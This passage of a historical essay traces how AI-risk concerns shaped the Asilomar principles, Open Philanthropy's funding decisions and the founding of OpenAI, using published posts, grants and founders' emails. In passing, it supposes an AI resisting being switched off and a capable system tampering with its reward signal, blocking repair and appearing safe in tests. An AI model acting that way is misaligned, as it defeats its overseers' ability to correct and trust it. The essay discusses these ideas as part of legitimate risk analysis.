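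The main product was a set of 23 principles. An FLI researcher first collected opinions from dozens of reports on AI by governments, universities and companies. FLI condensed them into a list, sent it to participants a month ahead and revised it based on their comments. Small groups then rewrote the principles at the conference, and everyone voted on the different versions. FLI kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported, and dropped some that Tegmark particularly liked.

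Most of the principles concern familiar matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. The last five appear under the heading "Longer-Term Issues". One calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, and another for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Tegmark thought the Puerto Rico participants would never have adopted these principles, since the most frightening word in their 2015 letter was "pitfalls".

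The final principle, "Common Good", states that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle" in nearly the same words in *Superintelligence*. This is the clearest sign of the book's influence in anything the two conferences produced.

Some of the principles are weaker than they look. Tegmark argued that they had "real teeth", because anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible violates the principle against firm assumptions about the limits of AI. That is true of people who are certain, but the principle on existential risk requires only efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so a sceptic who expects almost no impact can support it and do almost nothing. FLI also chose whom to invite, so agreement among 90% of its guests does not show that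 90% of AI researchers agreed.

More than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles after FLI put them online. On a panel at the conference, Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom and five others agreed that people would probably build superintelligence and that safety research was important. Musk told Tegmark afterwards that he was amazed at how quickly the subject had moved from the fringe to the mainstream. The fifth principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

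## How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was sceptical about AI risk before he made it a priority. He published his doubts in 2012 and, in 2016, his reasons for dropping most of them, so his change of mind is the best documented of any funder's.

### The missing experts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven results. That year Karnofsky met several people who told him about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, the charity that became MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled thinking that extremely powerful AI was possible and seeing no particular reason to assume that its goals would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who else believed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise.

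He assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to state. The institute's confidence also put him off, because its staff thought they might build human-level AI well ahead of everyone else.

Jaan Tallinn offered Karnofsky a simpler explanation in a May 2011 telephone call about the institute's work. According to the edited transcript, Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky came to share this view nearly four years later, but first he looked for the missing objection himself and thought he had found it.

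*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) illustrated the objection with Google Maps. The program scores routes by distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or ask for another, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky called such software a tool. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the best action itself, as if Google Maps also drove the car along the route.

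Bostrom's argument that a machine would resist being switched off applies to agents, which act to achieve goals, but not to tools, which only calculate and display results. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all existing software, so he expected advanced AI to be a tool too. People could then use a very capable tool to help design a safe agent.

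The institute wanted to work out goals that would make an all-powerful agent safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test it before switching it on. He concluded that widespread acceptance of the institute's arguments would make a catastrophe more likely.

Some people had replied to Karnofsky that programmers racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory. Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not address the example of ordinary software.

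He also had doubts about the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. He judged that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it. He added, two years before *Superintelligence* came out, that better achievements or endorsements might change his mind.

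### Second thoughts before the book

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI and machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were either uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. These colleagues did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation and talked to a few AI researchers.

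That June, his colleague Alexander Berger published an interim ranking, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014), which placed AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous machines. Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He guessed that researchers were inactive even though action might help, and he hoped to make AI a priority if that proved true.

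He had therefore begun to abandon his theory about the experts before *Superintelligence* went on sale. He skimmed the book before its release, possibly before his view began to change, but he recalled that its message seemed very similar to MIRI's, which he already knew, though clearer and more careful. He predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

### The book as a test of expert opinion

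The book's reception surprised him greatly. In his 2016 account he called the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update", meaning the point at which his beliefs shifted most. He gave these reasons:

- The book drew a great deal of favourable attention, some of it from public figures.
- Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem.
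- The explicit criticisms he saw, including those by AI researchers, did not seem compelling.
- No AI researcher he came across used an argument like his own distinction between tools and agents.
- Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

Most of these are observations about other people. The book could affect Karnofsky without teaching him anything about AI, because it made researchers respond to an argument they had been able to ignore when it came from a small charity. If they had a decisive objection they had not voiced, a best-seller by an Oxford philosopher was likely to prompt them to state it.

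To take invented numbers, suppose Karnofsky had thought the odds were 3 to 1 that experts had a strong unspoken objection. Suppose also that the chance of hearing no strong objection after such a book was 20% if one existed and 80% if none did. Hearing none would then change the odds to (3 × 20) to (1 × 80), or 3 to 4. The probability of an unspoken objection would fall from 75% to about 43%, even if he had learned nothing new about machines.

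Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks for Karnofsky's team, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, attended the Puerto Rico conference on the team's behalf. Karnofsky did not take FLI's letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. But the letter, the reports from the conference and everything else he knew convinced him he had been wrong to guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed.

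He then had to explain why so few experts had spoken up. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, because the risks mixed technical and social questions and had no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem. Tallinn had told him something similar in 2011.

### Was it a fair test?

Some of the favourable attention came from people with ties to Bostrom, such as Russell, and Karnofsky's account does not discount it for that reason. Berger's post had already named Russell as a computer scientist who wanted work to begin, so his concern was not new. Attention from Musk and Gates could show that the idea was spreading, but not what AI researchers thought.

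The critics' failure to produce a good objection is better evidence, because Bostrom's friends had no control over them, but someone still had to decide whether an objection was good. GiveWell's report of August 2015 called the critics' arguments in a discussion on the website Edge "largely unconvincing". It cited Russell's opinion that many of them had argued against the wrong idea, such as conscious machines full of negative emotions. For fuller answers, it referred readers to a collection by Luke Muehlhauser, who had been MIRI's director and now worked for GiveWell. The report therefore relied partly on people from one side of the argument to judge the other side's objections.

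Karnofsky and his colleagues also changed how they interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he took it as a sign of hidden objections, but by 2015 the team was treating it as a sign that the experts had not thought about the matter. GiveWell's report applied the new interpretation to the open letter. If the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they did not, they had not engaged with the question, which was a reason to err on the side of concern. By this reasoning, only signatories' public objections could have counted as evidence against the danger.

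Silence is hard to interpret because a busy scientist with a good objection may see no point in arguing with a philosopher. If the chance of hearing no strong objection when one existed was 60% instead of 20%, the same calculation lowers the odds of a hidden objection only from 3:1 to 2.25:1, and its probability from 75% to 69%.

The team later tried to reduce this weakness by approaching researchers it did not know well, especially likely critics. Karnofsky reported the results in a May 2016 post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project. He had asked for 35 conversations and held 25. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. But a few prominent people he suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk. He also warned that his advisers and the effective altruism movement might form an "echo chamber".

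The private conversations are the most persuasive part of Karnofsky's evidence. They began before the book, involved people with no reason to flatter Bostrom, and supported the idea that researchers had mostly not considered the problem. They are reasonable grounds for dropping the belief that experts had a decisive answer, but much weaker grounds for thinking a catastrophe likely. In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was probably not high, given the precautions he expected people to take.

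### What deep learning did to the tool objection

Karnofsky's tool argument depended on his assumptions that software tools would be easier to build than agents and that people would generally be able to inspect a program's reasoning. He became less confident in both assumptions as he learned more about machine learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, learned which controls to press to raise its score. Such a system already chooses actions to reach a goal, so it may be easier to build an effective agent this way than an effective tool. Deep learning makes a program's reasoning hard to follow because what the system has learned is spread across a network that no programmer wrote by hand. A tool protects its user much less if it gives an answer but cannot show how it reached that answer.

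He had always known he might be wrong on both points but had thought it unlikely. The growing excitement about these methods changed his mind, and could have done so without Bostrom. But it played a smaller part than his new view of the experts, and he kept the distinction between tools and agents. GiveWell still wrote in its 2015 report that advanced tools might arrive before agents and greatly change the situation.

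Karnofsky also cited improvements in how MIRI was run and his growing trust in the effective altruism movement. That trust came partly through Nick Beckstead, a housemate who had worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor factor. That is hard for anyone to judge in his own case, but his views shifted slowly and reluctantly between 2007 and 2014, which makes simple conformity unlikely.

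### From belief to money

In March 2015, eight months after *Superintelligence* came out, Open Philanthropy (2015) still ranked biosecurity first and placed AI in the next group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It called the Puerto Rico conference "a major update" and mentioned the book only as a source of arguments that the team wanted experts to assess. Karnofsky's later account gives the book more credit. The accounts may differ because he was describing his own beliefs in 2016 and his organisation's public reasons in 2015, but the earlier text was written closer to the events.

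Musk's $10 million donation made the decision harder because Open Philanthropy prefers causes that other donors neglect. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors. To find out, Open Philanthropy followed FLI's grant competition, and it contributed funding in August 2015. It wanted good proposals to succeed partly because rejection might discourage talented applicants from ever working on AI safety again.

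By September the team was considering a full-time hire for AI risk, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). It also commissioned Daniel Dewey, who had helped run FLI's competition, to survey the field. Over the same year Karnofsky significantly changed his mind about how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

This shift in timing was a large part of Karnofsky's case when he announced the new priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years. He wrote that without a real chance of this, he would still have made AI a focus area, but a lower priority.

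Karnofsky judged causes by their importance, neglect and tractability (the chance that work would help). The stakes made AI important. It was still neglected, because Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, but he now thought that researchers could start on some technical problems at once. One such problem involves how AI systems are rewarded. A game-playing system earns its reward by scoring points, but a much cleverer system with access to the real world might find that it could earn the maximum by tampering with its reward signal, then preventing anyone from repairing it. That system might look safe in tests because it had not yet discovered how to do this.

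Karnofsky's case differed from Bostrom's in emphasis. He expected AI's effects to be good on the whole, and he gave the danger of authoritarian governments or terrorists misusing it as much prominence as the danger of losing control. He was also committing staff time more than money. Open Philanthropy assigned Dewey to AI full time for 2016, with Karnofsky and Beckstead spending much of their time on it. It expected to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but was not sure it would find large grants to make in AI.

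Open Philanthropy found several AI grants to make. The first large one was $5.5 million to help launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It was Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grant up to that point, and it supported a researcher whose agreement had helped to change Karnofsky's mind.

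| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | FLI | $1,186,000 | More winners in FLI's grant competition |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.5 million | Launch of the centre |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support, with a seat on the board |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | General support |

OpenAI received about three-quarters of the money in the table. It first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

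Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on anything the money would buy. It wanted to be close to one of the few leading laboratories trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on safety. It also thought that plans made ten or more years ahead were usually unreliable, and that a place inside a leading laboratory would help it react to whatever happened. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for spreading AI widely, because some discoveries might need to stay secret, but it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

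Personal ties complicate these reasons. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked for OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. OpenAI did turn out to matter a great deal, but Amodei and Christiano were not independent judges of their own employer.

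Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained a respected funder's approval of it as a safety venture, rather than money. Open Philanthropy justified the grant's size by saying that OpenAI had plenty of other funding, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one donor. This fits Hoffman's point that OpenAI did not especially need the money, but it doesn't settle whether the board seat was worth the price.

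In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to fund MIRI, but in October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017).

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple who funded these grants, left much less of a record. In 2012, Karnofsky thanked Tuna, Amodei and Beckstead for commenting on a draft of his critique of the Singularity Institute, though he noted that this did not mean they agreed with it. Tuna therefore knew of the supposed danger from AI at least two years before *Superintelligence* came out. Neither she nor Moskovitz is known to have credited any book with changing their minds about AI during these years.

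The two donors' foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grants on its website in nearly the same words Open Philanthropy used. This shows that the donors accepted Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but not how closely they examined the argument. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave key staff, including himself, major weight in choosing causes, and he compared this to the way hedge funds follow their leaders' judgement. His account of why he changed his mind about AI does not mention either donor.

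Moskovitz has since discussed AI in long interviews, including one with Tim Ferriss that covers "the real risks of AI" (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*) and one with Stratechery (*An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*). Both took place years after the grants of 2015 to 2017, so they are weak evidence of what he believed when he began funding the work. Mark Zuckerberg, his former Harvard roommate and Facebook co-founder, was one of the best-known sceptics of AI risk at the time of the grants.

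## The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI, the laboratory that received Open Philanthropy's $30 million, started with an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. Three months earlier he had recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog, so both he and Musk had publicly praised the book before they began planning the laboratory. Musk's lawsuit later made their emails public.

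### Altman's two blog posts

Musk's 2024 complaint quotes 2014 posts in which Altman called general AI potentially the biggest development in technology ever and said the good companies working on it were "very secretive". In the quoted lines, Altman expresses excitement but no fear.

On 25 February 2015 Sam Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which argues that people should fear machine intelligence. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic", and his argument is similar to Bostrom's except for the last step.

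| Step in *Superintelligence* | Altman's version |
|---|---|
| Machines may come to out-think humans, at an unknown date | This is very likely at some point, perhaps in ten years and perhaps in a hundred |
| A lead may grow fast once a system improves itself | Progress may look slow and then "go vertical", though it may also be gradual |
| Intelligence does not bring good goals | The machine need not be evil, and would probably not care much about people either way |
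| Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful | Most goals could use resources that people now use, and survival would help with many of them |
| People must solve the problem of control first | Survival "may not be possible" |

Altman illustrated the fourth step with hand-washing. People wash off bacteria because the bacteria get in the way, not out of malice. He also expected someone to give a program the explicit goal of surviving and reproducing. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

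Other parts of the post draw little on Bostrom's five steps. One of Altman's favourite explanations for why no aliens are visible was that biological life always builds machines that wipe it out. He also suspected that human intelligence comes from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power. Gates put forward a similar idea at Boao a month later.

Altman's praise for Bostrom implies that he had read other treatments of the subject and thought Bostrom's the best. He had also talked to people who knew the argument well, and at the end of the second post he thanked seven people for reading drafts, among them Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei. His line about the greatest threat resembles Musk's remark the previous October that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. The book gave Altman a clear version of the argument, but he could have learned most of it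 from his friends and the news.

The second post, from early March, turned to remedies. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked governments to regulate superhuman AI and proposed a new American agency for the purpose. He wanted:

- companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do, without revealing their methods;
- developers past a certain point to work only on computers cut off from networks, to get human approval for each round of self-improvement and to let outsiders review some of the code;
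- the first superhuman machine to obey rules against harming humanity, and to detect rival machines without acting against them;
- generous public funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

He admitted that nobody knew how to build the rules into a machine, and he expected the safeguards to stop only accidents. He suggested estimating when the danger would come by working out when a computer could simulate a brain's 100 trillion connections, each carrying about five signals a second, or 500 trillion signals a second in total. VentureBeat reported the post the same day and noted that it followed recent comments by Musk and Gates.

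Altman shared Bostrom's belief that the first superintelligent machine would matter a great deal, and he wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Within three months he proposed starting a group of his own, which he meant to be one of the good guys.

### From a letter to a laboratory

Later in March, according to the complaint, Altman asked Musk to help him draft an open letter to the American government about AI. Hassabis heard rumours of the letter and wrote to Musk in April. Musk replied that regulation might speed up AI in the long run, because without it a disaster could lead to a ban on the research. Five days after first writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Musk came to think that the board existed to slow down regulation.

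According to the complaint, Altman and Musk's letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Hawking and Wozniak. Musk's lawyers seem to have confused it with an open letter organised by FLI. Altman had suggested in June that he and Musk hold their letter back, and their later emails from that year don't mention it.

Altman emailed his proposal to Musk on the evening of 25 May, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the published messages. He wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and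 the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman's conclusion also depends on the new laboratory being safer than Google and on its arrival not pushing Google to hurry. He did not argue for either assumption in the email.

On 24 June 2015, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk a detailed plan for the lab. Its mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View and receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. Because the value of those shares would not depend on what they built, they would have less reason to put profit ahead of caution.

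Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When the right use was not obvious, five governors would decide: Altman, Musk, Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Altman, Musk and Gates had recommended *Superintelligence*, and Moskovitz was funding Open Philanthropy's study of AI risk. But Altman gave no reason for his choices, and the other four men's wealth and fame would explain them just as well. He did not propose any AI researchers as governors or explain how a technology controlled by five people would count as distributed.

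In March Altman had presented regulation as the answer to the danger, but by June he was treating it as something to accompany building the technology he feared. The regulation letter was the fifth and last point in his numbered email to Musk, as reproduced by The Decoder. He wanted to wait until the laboratory was running and then release the letter himself, without Musk's name if Musk preferred. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

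In August Altman brought Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and a handful of others together for dinner to discuss the idea. By 20 November he had dropped Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz from the plan. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to that rule.

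Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator. He also questioned the plan for a pure non-profit and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. OpenAI later emphasized this suggestion in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), its reply to his lawsuit.

Two days later Musk told Altman and Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of the $100 million they had planned to raise, because he thought the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

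On 8 December the founders registered the non-profit in Delaware. Its certificate committed it to benefiting the public and to sharing technology openly "when applicable". They announced OpenAI on 11 December, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Brockman as chief technology officer. The announcement gave OpenAI's goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole".

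### Sixteen emails

The compilation contains 16 messages that the founders sent between 25 May and 11 December 2015. The table shows how many of them touch on each subject, and one message can count toward several subjects.

| Subject | Messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and pay | 11 | Musk, 8 December: the "whole point" of the announcement is to attract talent |
| Building advanced AI or leading the research | 5 | Altman, 24 June: create the first general AI |
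| Rival companies | 5 | Altman, 25 May: someone other than Google should be first |
| Keeping AI out of a few hands | 4 | Brockman, 22 November: humanity should win, not one company |
| Danger from AI, safety or regulation | 3 | Altman, 20 November: the board must approve risky releases |
| Any book | 0 | |

These counts do not show which of the founders' motives mattered most. Recruiting served their other aims, and people use email for practical business like salaries. The founders also had unrecorded conversations by telephone and over dinner. Two of them had already recommended Bostrom, so they did not need to cite him to each other.

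The order in which the subjects came up is more informative. All three messages about danger date from 20 November or earlier. When Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on 8 December, both men left out safety and warned against concentrated power. Brockman had told Musk that the text should appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Many researchers disliked talk of doom, so leaving out safety would have made sense even if Musk and Altman were as frightened as before.

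References to Google also changed. In May it was mentioned as the company that might build general AI first. By December its DeepMind was mentioned mainly as a competing employer, and Altman expected it to make his recruits "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. The earlier worry returned once OpenAI was running. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

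Musk gave his own reasons for founding OpenAI that April, after The New York Times asked him about Zuckerberg's criticism of his fears about AI. He told his aide that a powerful technology is always double-edged, and that it was wise to spread AI's power so that no one company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. The answer was for a journalist, but he wrote it eight years before he sued OpenAI. He cited the dangers of both AI and monopoly, and mentioned neither Page nor Bostrom.

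### Why Brockman and Sutskever joined

Brockman came to the project through an interest in AI much older than the book. He wrote on his blog that he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence in the year after high school and tried to write a chatbot. It could talk convincingly only about the weather, so he gave up on AI for years. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk, he was drawn back in 2013 and 2014, while working at the payments company Stripe, because he kept seeing news of problems that deep learning had solved and found that some of his best college friends had moved into the field.

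Brockman wrote that each guest came to the August dinner with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision of building safe AI" for the benefit of humanity. In *Greg*, a tribute on his blog, Altman recalled driving Brockman home. Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, said he would join, and spent the second half planning logistics. He then recruited most of the founding team. Safety was part of what attracted him, but by his account the focus on it came from Musk and Altman.

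Ilya Sutskever was the scientist the others most wanted. He had helped create AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Altman said he had "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and arranged a dinner, according to Fortune (2025). Sutskever hesitated to leave Google and, according to the complaint, a call from Musk on launch day persuaded him. The emails neither confirm this nor rule it out. That morning Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a "solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. At 12.15 Altman reported that Sutskever had just committed, but did not mention a call.

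Scientists accepted much lower pay to join OpenAI, presumably because they cared about the mission, the colleagues or the freedom to publish. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, then raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch. One recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

Sutskever's reasons are clearest in a letter that he and Brockman sent Musk and Altman in September 2017, when the four were quarrelling over who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI. In the letter, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but told Musk that his terms would let him create one too.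 They also criticised AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. They told Altman they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

### Many AIs or one

Bostrom had warned against races, because each developer has a reason to skimp on safety to avoid coming second. OpenAI added a competitor, and its founders planned to share their results with the others. On the day of the launch, they explained why to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said they wanted many AIs rather than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but thought that was acceptable if everyone could use them. Levy asked whether such access would also help a villain. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep bad ones in check, and that "many, many AIs"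 would do the same.

Altman had already hinted at this idea in another blog post from early 2015, suggesting that if people could make a bad AI, they might also make a good one to stop it. This is hard to reconcile with his March post, in which he expected the first superhuman machine to matter most. If the first machine gains a decisive lead, good ones built later may be unable to stop it.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked its plan in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If built slightly wrong, the bomb destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

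Alexander's argument had two parts. First, if AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks, which he called a "hard takeoff", there will be no period in which many people have AIs that balance one another. Second, Altman and Levy had talked about who would use a superintelligence, but Alexander doubted that anybody could control one. He pictured a race between a careful Dr Good and a careless Dr Amoral. Dr Good's only hope is to be far enough ahead to have time for testing, but if Dr Good publishes everything, Dr Amoral can download it and switch the machine on first.

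Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He and the founders were therefore partly disagreeing about a probability. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives suddenly and is hard to control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openness adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction in that case, and otherwise takes ten points off the risk of tyranny. If extinction and tyranny are equally bad, openness is the better policy whenever *p* is below 50%. If extinction is ten times as bad, it is better only when

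10 × (1 − *p*) > 10 × 10 × *p*

which holds when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Alexander thought extinction so much worse than monopoly that he would need a far stronger case for openness than he had seen. He went through the fears of monopoly one by one. Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable but lost ground to rivals, and governments can break up or regulate companies. A firm could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for officials to react, and in that case openness would be at its most dangerous. This last argument is his strongest, but he was less convincing about power that a company gains more slowly, since it can do a lot of harm without defeating an army.

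Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, was more cautious. He thought greater openness was probably good for society in the short term but feared it could worsen a "racing dynamic" in the longer term. When several teams are close together, a team that pauses for safety loses its place, and competitors "may accept higher levels of existential risk" to get ahead. Openness about safety techniques and a project's goals seemed beneficial to him, but he found openness about code and scientific results harder to judge.

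Bostrom's answer also depended on whose interests count. People alive now may want AI to arrive before they die, and openness would probably bring it sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should care much more about whether AI goes well than about when it arrives. He noted that firms often publish research out of self-interest, because doing original work keeps their staff skilled enough to understand research done elsewhere.

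Krakovna (2016) surveyed the dispute for FLI in *Clopen AI*, and observed that the AI safety community itself disagreed and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

The founders discussed Alexander's post in private. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published file sent Musk a link to it and warned him that openness might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever answered within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument fairly, including the term "hard takeoff", and wrote that OpenAI ought to publish less as it got nearer to its goal. He took the laboratory's name to mean that people would share in the benefits of AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because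 it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

Brockman drafted a gentler public version for *Wired* that March. He wrote that giving research away seemed best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He still thought many agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he did not claim to have all the answers.

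Sutskever's reply addresses the danger of publishing a recipe. It was not a retreat under pressure, because Altman had left room for secrecy in June and November, before anyone criticised the plan. The reply does not answer the objection about racing, since a secretive OpenAI would still be another competitor for DeepMind to beat. The founders also did not explain to Alexander's readers how they would control the machine.

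Bostrom's influence shows in Altman's fears but is hard to find in the organization he built. A planner who followed Bostrom's book would have put the control problem first and tried to avoid a race. Altman made safety a requirement and gave the board a veto over risky releases, but the mission in his June plan was to create general AI before anyone else did. The reasoning in the May email would hold up without the book, because Altman's friends could have given him the same fear and Musk already had it. Without Google, however, Altman would have lacked his stated reason for acting at once. Musk's alarm about Google and DeepMind went back at least to the failed bid of 2013, before *Superintelligence* was published.

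### The billion dollars

The $1 billion in the announcement was a pledge, and the founders raised only about a seventh of it for the non-profit. OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million in total.

In his complaint, Musk similarly puts his own share at more than $44 million by September 2020, including more than $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and about $3.5 million in each of the next two years. He also paid the rent on the first office. By the time of the trial, OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gave the figure as $38 million.

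Musk had promised to cover whatever others did not. If the others gave $90 million, his share of the $1 billion was about $910 million, and he paid less than 5% of it. He had set no deadline in the email, and he left the board in 2018 after the quarrel over control, so he may have felt released from the promise. The larger figure also helped OpenAI by signaling to recruits and rivals, as Musk had wanted, that the laboratory would last.

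Even by the lowest estimate, Musk gave OpenAI almost four times the $10 million he had promised FLI for safety research. Some of OpenAI's work was also on safety, but the comparison suggests that by 2016 he had more faith in building AI himself than in paying academics to make it safe.

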